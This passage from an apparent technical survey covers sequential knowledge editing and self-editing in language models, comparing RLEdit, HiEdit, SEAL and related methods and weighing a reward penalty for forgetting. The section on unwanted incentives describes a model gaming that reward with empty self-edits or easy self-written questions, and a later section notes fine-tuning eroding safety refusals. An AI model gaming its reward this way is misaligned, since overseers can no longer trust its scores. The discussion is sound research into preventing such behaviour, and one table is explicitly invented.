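Li and colleagues compared RLEdit with AlphaEdit and plain fine-tuning on Llama-3-8B, using batches of 100 facts from ZsRE. The table shows accuracy on all the edited questions at the end of each stream:

| Edits | Plain fine-tuning | AlphaEdit | RLEdit |
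|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 30.5% | 94.5% | 88.7% |
| 5,000 | 21.1% | 93.8% | 85.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.8% | 89.6% | 86.5% |
| 20,000 | 13.2% | 77.7% | 91.4% |

AlphaEdit leads up to 10,000 edits, then falls behind. RLEdit reaches its own highest score at the end of the longest stream, which is surprising if each edit damages earlier ones. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation in *More Edits, More Stable*. RLEdit rescales its inputs using their average and spread over all the edits so far, and these estimates improve as the stream gets longer. They found that edits worked better when others had come before them, and that RLEdit collapsed without the rescaling. The average score over the whole stream could therefore rise because the model learns later facts better, even while it forgets earlier ones.

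An editor can also handle this many edits without a reward. *UltraEdit* (2025) describes one that needs no training and calculates each update directly. In tests by Ma and colleagues with 20,000 ZsRE edits, it scored 90.1% on the Llama model, compared with 91.1% for RLEdit. On Mistral-7B, it scored 85.3%, compared with 71.6% for RLEdit. UltraEdit uses the same kind of rescaling as RLEdit, so rescaling may contribute more to RLEdit's stability than the term for earlier edits does.

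### Choosing where to edit

*HiEdit* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, April 2026) splits the editor into two networks. For each fact, one network chooses which of the language model's weight matrices to change, and the other computes the changes. With ZsRE and Llama-3-8B, the first network picks six of twelve matrices. It bases this choice on the gradients, whereas SCoL's language model writes out a list of layers.

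The network that computes the changes has nearly the same reward as RLEdit, including the term for the last ten edits. The reward for the network that chooses the matrices is the difference between this reward and the reward for changing all twelve matrices, so it is positive only when a partial update does better than a full one. HiEdit also measures KL divergence from the model just before each edit instead of from the original model, so small changes to unrelated knowledge could build up over thousands of edits. Wang, Sun and colleagues didn't test HiEdit without the term for earlier edits.

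They did measure accuracy on the earliest edits. After applying 8,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B one at a time, they retested the first ones separately, apparently the first 500. These scores average the original and reworded questions:

| Method | All 8,000 edits | Earliest edits |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 36.2% | 38.3% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 8.6% | 8.8% |
| AlphaEdit | 15.4% | 9.1% |
| RLEdit | 80.5% | 70.7% |
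| HiEdit | 81.0% | 75.2% |

HiEdit's advantage over RLEdit is much larger on the earliest edits than on the whole stream. In one version of the editor, accuracy on the earliest edits was 63.4% with RLEdit, which changed all twelve matrices, and 73.7% with HiEdit. Changing six matrices at random gave 68.0% or 69.7%, depending on whether the editor had trained with random choices. Roughly half of the gain therefore came from changing fewer matrices, regardless of which ones the network picked. Similarly, a fixed rule achieved nearly all of SCoL's retention.

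Wang, Sun and colleagues also tracked the first 500 edits in streams of up to 20,000. Accuracy on these edits declined significantly after 5,000 edits with the other methods, but held up better with HiEdit. Their example of an early edit is the Leedstown question. After 2,000 edits, AlphaEdit's model still gave the correct answer, RLEdit's gave General Motors, and the fine-tuned model produced fragments of code. By 8,000 edits, AlphaEdit's output no longer made sense either. HiEdit's model still gave Bethlehem Steel after 20,000, but this is only one example, chosen by HiEdit's developers.

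The number of separate updates may matter more than the number of facts. Li and colleagues also applied 8,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B, but in 400 batches of 20. With AlphaEdit, the model then answered 86.8% of the edited questions correctly, compared with 16.2% when Wang, Sun and colleagues applied the edits one at a time. With RLEdit, the scores were 89.4% for batches and 81.4% for single edits. The two groups ran these tests separately, so other differences may have contributed.

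The scoring method can change which editor ranks higher. On CounterFact, a collection of deliberately false facts, the usual test checks only whether the model assigns the new answer a higher probability than the old one. By that measure, plain fine-tuning retained the earliest edits better than HiEdit, 62.8% to 58.2%. When Wang, Sun and colleagues checked whether each token of the new answer was the model's top choice, fine-tuning scored 0.03% and HiEdit scored 23.05%. A reward based on the usual test would barely reflect how severely fine-tuning had damaged the model.

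### Forgetting or failure to learn

A low score after a stream of edits can mean that the model forgot earlier edits or that it never learned some of them. This distinction matters in *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, where Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026) taught models that process images and text to recognize culturally specific things, such as the nadaswaram, a wind instrument. Existing editing methods could correct single mistakes, but performance fell rapidly as edits accumulated.

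Comparing the first and last quarters of such a stream can help separate the two causes. Suppose the stream has 400 edits and the experimenter tests edits 1–100 and 301–400 after the last update. If the model scores 30% on the first quarter and 80% on the last, it can still learn and has probably forgotten many of the early edits. If the scores are 80% and 30%, the model has kept the early edits but failed to learn the later ones. If both are 30%, the model has probably become hard to edit, though it may have forgotten the early edits as well. To tell whether it ever learned them, the experimenter needs the scores taken right after each edit, which form the diagonal of the accuracy matrix.

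The benchmark from Nikandrou and colleagues suits this comparison because they selected concepts the model failed to recognize before editing, so a high score in either quarter can't come from concepts it already knew.

After 8,000 edits, plain fine-tuning did equally badly on the earliest edits and on the whole stream, and the model produced nonsense even when asked about recent facts. This suggests general damage, not just the loss of old edits. With RLEdit, the earliest edits scored about ten points below the average, as expected from forgetting.

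RLSEdit, a method from Wang, Lyu and colleagues, recalculates the weights to fit all the edits so far, without a trained editor or a reward. After 10,000 CounterFact edits on Llama-3-8B, it succeeded on 89.9% of all edits, 81.3% of the first 4,000 and 71.2% of the first 500. If these scores are comparable, it succeeded on about 96% of the last 6,000. The model was still learning new facts well, so the overall average understates how many of the early ones it had lost.

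### From single facts to passages

RLEdit's editor collapses when it isn't trained over whole streams of edits, which is a reason to train self-editing models on accumulated edits too, though this would probably help them less. An editor trained on only one version of the language model can produce unsuitable weight changes once that model has changed. SEAL's inner update computes new gradients from the current weights at every step, so it adapts to earlier edits even though its outer loop never trained on them.

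The results with batches also suggest an experiment for self-edits. The program could collect 20 passages and train on them together, instead of merging an adapter after each one. This would reduce 100 updates to five and allow some training steps within a batch to correct damage done by others. However, the model wouldn't learn from any passage until the batch was full.

The number of edits these systems can handle doesn't carry over to self-edits, because a fact is a much smaller update than a passage. In one version of RLEdit's editor, each edit makes only a rank-one change to a matrix, while a ten-line self-edit in SEAL takes about 110 training steps with a rank-32 adapter. Counted in statements, the streams are closer in length than they seem, since SCoL's 100 passages came with up to 3,000 lines of implications. The tests also differ, because model editing mostly tests the edited question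 or a rewording of it. A model could pass these tests without being able to use what it had learned, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test questions that combine several facts.

Training over thousands of edits is also much faster with an editor. RLEdit takes about 0.22 seconds per fact, including the time to train the editor, so 20,000 edits take a little over an hour. At SEAL's 30 to 45 seconds per self-edit, the same number would take seven to ten days, not counting the time to try multiple candidates for each passage.

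RLEdit's ten-edit window could reduce part of that compute for self-edits. SCoL tests every earlier passage for each candidate, so its reward takes more compute as the stream grows. Testing only ten earlier passages would keep the amount constant. But if those were the ten most recent, as in RLEdit, the reward would no longer reflect damage to older passages. Drawing the ten at random from the whole stream would take the same compute and give every earlier passage some chance of being tested.

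## Arguments for and against penalizing forgetting in the reward

RLEdit and SCoL both train with a reward that penalizes damage to earlier material, but the reward does not affect the text of a self-edit in either system. RLEdit's editor computes weight changes, and SCoL's model only picks layers. No published experiment appears to apply a forgetting penalty to self-edit text, so the argument for such a penalty relies on reasoning and on results from related systems.

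### What a penalty could teach the model

Suppose the model writes two self-edits about the Harrow Bridge. The first has lines such as "The bridge opened in 1931", while the second names the Harrow Bridge in every line. After training on the first, the model might answer "1931" when asked about a different bridge from an earlier passage. This error wouldn't lower SEAL's reward, which uses only questions about the Harrow passage. If the first self-edit scores 0.67 on those questions and the second scores 0.60, the outer loop trains the model to write more text like the first. If the first also lowers the mean score on earlier passages by 0.10 and the second by only 0.02, subtracting these drops from the reward gives 0.57 and 0.58, so the outer loop would favor the second.

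A designer could anticipate this error. Wang and colleagues put the passage's title above every line before training, a practice they took from SEAL, and this probably helps. Other protective features are harder to guess. O'Neill and colleagues found that varied text did far less harm to earlier facts than repeated statements, and there may be many such features that nobody has tested. With a penalty, the designer doesn't need to know them, because the outer loop reinforces whatever text does less damage.

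Some evidence for such a penalty comes from *in-context editing*, which puts a new fact in the model's prompt without changing its weights. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward with separate terms for paraphrased questions and for retention. Without the retention term, the retention score fell noticeably. With fewer terms, the rewards within a group of candidates also tended to vary less, which gives reinforcement learning a weaker training signal. A penalty could similarly help SEAL by giving different rewards to self-edits that score equally well on the new passage.

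### Do the candidate texts differ enough?

A penalty on the text can help only if the candidate texts differ in how much damage they do. If the damage comes mostly from the learning rate or the design of the adapters, it would be better to fix those. An experimenter could find out as follows:

1. Take a model that already holds 20 merged self-edits, and have it write several candidates for a new passage.
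2. Apply each candidate to a fresh copy of this model at several learning rates, and repeat every combination with different random seeds.
3. Record the accuracy on the new passage and the mean drop on the 20 earlier ones.
4. Compare how much the drop varies between texts with how much it varies between learning rates.

Here is an invented result, with the mean drops in percentage points:

| | Low rate | Medium rate | High rate | Average |
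|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 1 | 4 | 13 | 6 |
| Text B | 2 | 5 | 14 | 7 |
| Text C | 3 | 6 | 15 | 8 |
| Average | 2 | 5 | 14 | 7 |

The averages vary much less across the three texts (standard deviation 0.8 points) than across the three learning rates (5.1 points). Lowering the learning rate would therefore help far more than choosing a better text, provided the model still learned the new passage.

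Chance also makes the texts look different. Twenty passages have about 100 questions, so one lost answer lowers accuracy by about one percentage point. Before comparing the two sources of variation, the experimenter should estimate how much repeated runs of the same text differ and subtract the part of the variance between texts that this explains. The test should also be repeated on many passages.

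A result like the one in the table wouldn't rule out a penalty. Once she has chosen a learning rate, only the differences within that rate's column matter. If the damage from different texts follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point, the least harmful of five candidates does about 1.2 points less damage than average. The actual reduction would be smaller, since the reward also depends on accuracy on the new passage. But several rounds of training could shift the whole distribution, so that a typical self-edit did less damage than the least harmful of the original five.

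Both the training settings and the text can greatly affect forgetting. In Cho and colleagues' stance-detection experiment, even a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ reduced the share of correct answers that the model kept to 82.2%, compared with 97% at 10⁻⁷, without a larger gain on the new task. O'Neill and colleagues found a large effect of the text when they compared two very different kinds. SEAL's candidates all answer the same request and probably differ much less. In each round, Cheong and colleagues had the model write five requests, then three self-edits from each request for every passage. Those 15 candidates per passage would be a better sample for the test.

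*Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (2026) gives another reason to expect the text to matter. It introduces a method for training a text generator so that fine-tuning a target model on the text has a chosen effect on that model. The effect must be a differentiable quantity, and the probability of the correct answers to old questions is one.

### Can the model know what to protect?

SEAL's model is given only the new passage when it writes a self-edit because, as Zweiger and colleagues point out, its weights can't feasibly go in the prompt. So even if the reward penalized a self-edit for causing forgetting, the model would have no list of earlier passages to help it avoid the same damage next time.

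Some protective habits don't require such a list. For example, it makes sense to name the bridge in every line, whichever other bridges the model has learned about. The weights also store the earlier edits, so a model that still has information about another bridge could in principle write a line that distinguishes the two.

An outer loop like SCoL's would make that second possibility difficult to learn, because it trains the model as it was at the start of the round, before any of the edits in the stream. Suppose one text did less damage only because the model had just learned about another bridge. The model would be trained to prefer that text in general, because nothing in the prompt or the weights would reflect the earlier edit. Over many streams, it could learn which texts are safer on average, but not which text is safest after a particular history.

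A simpler solution is to put the missing information in the prompt. A search program could find earlier passages that resemble the new one and add their titles or a few lines from their self-edits. Cho and colleagues tested a related choice by having a model pick two of four familiar tasks to replay. When a model with four billion weights saw both the list and the new task, its picks led to 95.7% retention on other tasks, compared with 92.9% for random picks. Models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights did no better than chance, so the information may help only more capable models.

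The prompt could also include the amount of damage without identifying what was damaged. Zhang and Li's system gives later editing sessions the number of hidden test problems that each earlier candidate fixed and the number it broke, but not the problems themselves. Zhang and Li don't compare this with a version that lacks these counts, so it is unclear how much the counts help.

### The cost of testing old passages

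Suppose a training round has 50 passages and ten candidates for each. Without a penalty, the program tests each candidate on one set of questions, for a total of 500. With a penalty that covers every passage so far, each candidate for passage t needs t sets:

10 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 10 × 1,275 = 12,750.

Penalizing forgetting requires 25.5 times as many question sets. With about five questions per set, the model has to answer almost 64,000 questions instead of 2,500. The total grows with the square of the number of passages, so a round of 1,000 passages would need about five million sets instead of 10,000.

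Penalizing forgetting means asking the model extra questions about earlier passages, but it requires no additional fine-tuning runs, and answering short questions takes little compute compared with fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues tested every earlier passage, and a round took about 4.3 hours, or roughly 31 seconds per candidate. SEAL needs 30 to 45 seconds to train and test a self-edit on a single passage. The comparison is rough because the hardware and settings differ, but it suggests that the extra questions aren't a serious obstacle at 50 passages.

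For longer streams, testing each candidate on a random sample of at most ten earlier passages would keep the compute per candidate constant. A round of 50 passages would then need 4,950 question sets. All the candidates for one passage should be tested on the same sample, so that none scores higher just because its questions were easier.

The loss of parallel computation is harder to avoid. The program can still train the ten candidates for a passage at the same time, but it has to merge one of them before starting on the next passage. Wang and colleagues list this among SCoL's limitations.

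### Why not replay the old material instead?

The experimenter has to store questions about earlier passages to compute the penalty. She could instead train the model on this stored material at every update, which would repair forgetting directly rather than teach the model to avoid it.

Replay requires the developer to keep earlier material for as long as the model goes on learning, while a forgetting penalty requires it only during the outer loop. After that, the model could write protective self-edits about passages that nobody has stored, which would matter for private documents that a company has to delete. If the developer can keep the material, however, the penalty is worth adding only if it improves on a model that already uses replay.

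One system combines replay with a reward that counts forgetting. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CAMR*, trained a small selector network that chooses what a language model trains on next. For each new example, the selector has three options: train on it together with randomly chosen old examples, include more old examples on related subjects, or skip it because the model already knows it. The reward is

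r = Δ_new + λₕ · Δ_old − λ_c · cost,

where Δ_new and Δ_old are the reductions in error on the new example and on a random sample of old ones, and the cost is the amount of text used for training. The selector chooses existing examples and doesn't write any, so this isn't a test of self-edit text.

Yang and colleagues trained all the weights of Qwen3-8B-Base on 100,000 facts in sequence. Afterward, the model answered 45.8% of the original questions correctly without replay, 89.1% with random replay and 92.9% when a trained selector chose the examples to replay. In a separate test with 4, 8 or 16 old examples per update, the selector beat random replay by only 0.1 to 0.6 points. When they stopped training the selector with the reward, scores on four other tasks fell by at most 1.9 points. None of their ablations removes only the reward's retention term, but that term can hardly have contributed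 much in the separate test, where the whole selector added at most 0.6 points.

The results differed with low-rank adapters, which SEAL uses. Random replay reached 41.6% after 100,000 facts, while the selector reached 82.5%. The selector's run used its own learning-rate schedule and a larger replay budget than the default, which may explain part of the difference. Still, random replay may not make a forgetting penalty unnecessary when the inner update trains an adapter.

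### Unwanted incentives

A penalty for lost accuracy can discourage learning, because a model that never learned a passage can't forget it. In SCoL's formula, each earlier passage's drop is divided by the number of earlier passages. If one adds up the rewards over a stream of 50, a lasting drop on passage 1 counts

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/49 ≈ 4.48

times. Suppose λ is 1, and accuracy on passage 1 rises from 0.33 to 0.60 but falls to 0.50 at the next edit and stays there. The passage contributes 0.60 − 4.48 × 0.10, or about 0.15, to the total reward. If the model learned nothing and stayed at 0.33, the passage would contribute 0.33. The total reward is higher without learning, even though the model then knows less at the end.

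SCoL largely avoids this problem because it compares candidates only by their immediate rewards. At that point, the first scores on earlier passages are fixed, so the model can't lower them. An experimenter who wants to train on the whole stream could add the current accuracy on old passages to the reward instead of subtracting the drop. This ranks candidates the same way at any single step but removes the benefit of learning less at the start. RLEdit's reward similarly counts current errors on recent facts.

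The model could also write an almost empty self-edit, which teaches nothing but does no damage. Whether this earns a higher reward than a good self-edit depends on the strength of the penalty, λ. Suppose the model is on passage 41 and a good self-edit would raise accuracy on it by 14 points. With λ = 1, the good self-edit beats an empty one unless it lowers the mean score on the 40 old passages by more than 14 points. With λ = 40, which gives every answer the same weight, a mean drop of 0.35 points cancels the gain, and losing just one answer out of 200 lowers the mean by 0.5 points. A strong penalty would therefore need a second condition, such as a minimum gain on the new passage.

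Another risk is that the model preserves answers to the test questions without preserving the knowledge behind them. *ForgetBench* (2026), which tracks facts over long streams of edits, reports that AlphaEdit kept high accuracy on the questions used for earlier edits but was much less accurate when those questions were reworded. A penalty based on a fixed set of questions could favor self-edits with the same weakness. Yang and colleagues draw a new random sample of old examples for each update and keep that sample out of the training batch. For self-edits, the experimenter could also reword the questions and reserve some for the final test.

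Most text doesn't come with questions that test whether a model remembers it. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own while the passage is still in its prompt, which would make a penalty possible for ordinary documents. But if the reward also trained the model's question writing, the model could learn to ask easy questions, such as whether a town in the passage has a bridge. To prevent this, a separate, frozen model should write the questions.

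Finally, the model should forget some facts. Suppose the toll on the Harrow Bridge is two dollars in passage 12 but has risen to three in passage 41. The stored question still has "two dollars" as its reference answer, so the reward treats a correct update as forgetting. With λ = 1, the penalty is only 0.20/40, or 0.005. With λ = 40, it is 0.20, the same amount that one correct answer about the new passage adds to the reward.

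Yang and colleagues handle this by retiring a fact when a newer one explicitly replaces it, or when both fill a slot that can hold only one value. They stop replaying the retired fact and stop counting it in the retention score. On a stream with 300 replacements for every 2,700 new facts, the model gave the new answers a higher average probability than the obsolete ones at every reported checkpoint. Those facts came with labels for subject and relation, but passages have no such labels, so a program would first have to detect that two passages disagree about the toll.

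### Behavior that no question covers

The penalty covers only what the program tests, but an edit can damage anything the model could do before. Cho and colleagues trained a model with four billion weights on stance detection and measured its accuracy on four other tasks that no method replayed. Average accuracy on these tasks fell by 4.3 points without replay and by 4.0 points when the model replayed one familiar task, but rose by 0.9 points when it replayed four familiar tasks. A penalty might likewise protect untested abilities better if it covered a broader range of tasks, which is a reason to include questions on arithmetic, general knowledge and instruction-following as well as on earlier passages.

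An average over many tasks can hide a serious loss on one of them. When Cho and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-weight model at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, average accuracy on the other tasks fell by only 3.0 points, but accuracy on the worst-affected task fell by 19.6. Penalizing the largest drop as well as the mean would catch such a loss, though the largest drop is a noisier measure than the mean.

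Questions about SQuAD passages don't test safety behavior, such as refusing to help with a dangerous request, so it is easy to overlook. Chen and colleagues included two safety tests when they measured forgetting after fine-tuning on harmless tasks, but their overall score combines these with tests of knowledge and mathematics, so it doesn't show how much safety behavior the models lost.

Fine-tuning can change behavior that the training text doesn't cover. *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* cites research on *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations, and on data poisoning through harmless inputs. Training on a list of facts about a bridge is a much milder case than either, and it is unclear how much safety behavior a hundred such lists would erode. An experimenter could measure this by giving the model a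 fixed set of dangerous requests after every edit and counting the refusals. The test should also include ordinary requests, since a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

### A penalty or a hard limit

With a penalty, a large enough gain on the new passage can justify any amount of damage. A hard limit rules out some damage regardless of the gain. Suppose the model writes three self-edits for the same passage:

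| Self-edit | New accuracy | Mean drop | Reward at λ = 1 | Reward at λ = 5 | Within a limit of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.40 | no |
| B | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.50 | yes |
| C | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | yes |

A weak penalty selects A, while a stronger penalty and the limit both select B. The limit is easier to interpret, because an experimenter can more easily decide how much forgetting to accept than choose a value for λ. But it treats a drop of 0.029 very differently from one of 0.031. Hoy and Celik acknowledge that STABLE's gate can reject worthwhile edits that slightly exceed the budget, and they suggest adapting the budget to the task's importance.

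If all five candidates in the outer loop exceed a limit on forgetting, they all fail equally, and the model gets no information about which was the least harmful. A penalty would still rank them, which matters most early in training, when few self-edits may meet the limit.

Some ways to limit forgetting don't require retesting the model on old questions. In SEAL's puzzle experiments, Zweiger and colleagues discarded any choice of settings that required more than 375 training steps. They did this to save computation, but fewer steps would probably also cause less forgetting. Zhang and Li cap the size of each weight change at a tenth of the size of the matrix it modifies. Such caps take little computation, but they don't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones of the same size.

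The experimenter can also set a limit and let the program find the penalty that meets it. If f is the average damage in the latest batch of edits and ε is the limit, the program updates

λ ← max(0, λ + κ(f − ε)),

where κ is a small positive step size. The penalty grows while the damage is above the limit and shrinks while it is below. This controls the average damage during training, not the damage from any single edit, so a gate would still be useful once the model is running. The share of self-edits that the gate then has to shrink or reject, compared with the share for a model trained without the penalty, would show whether the model had learned to write safer ones.
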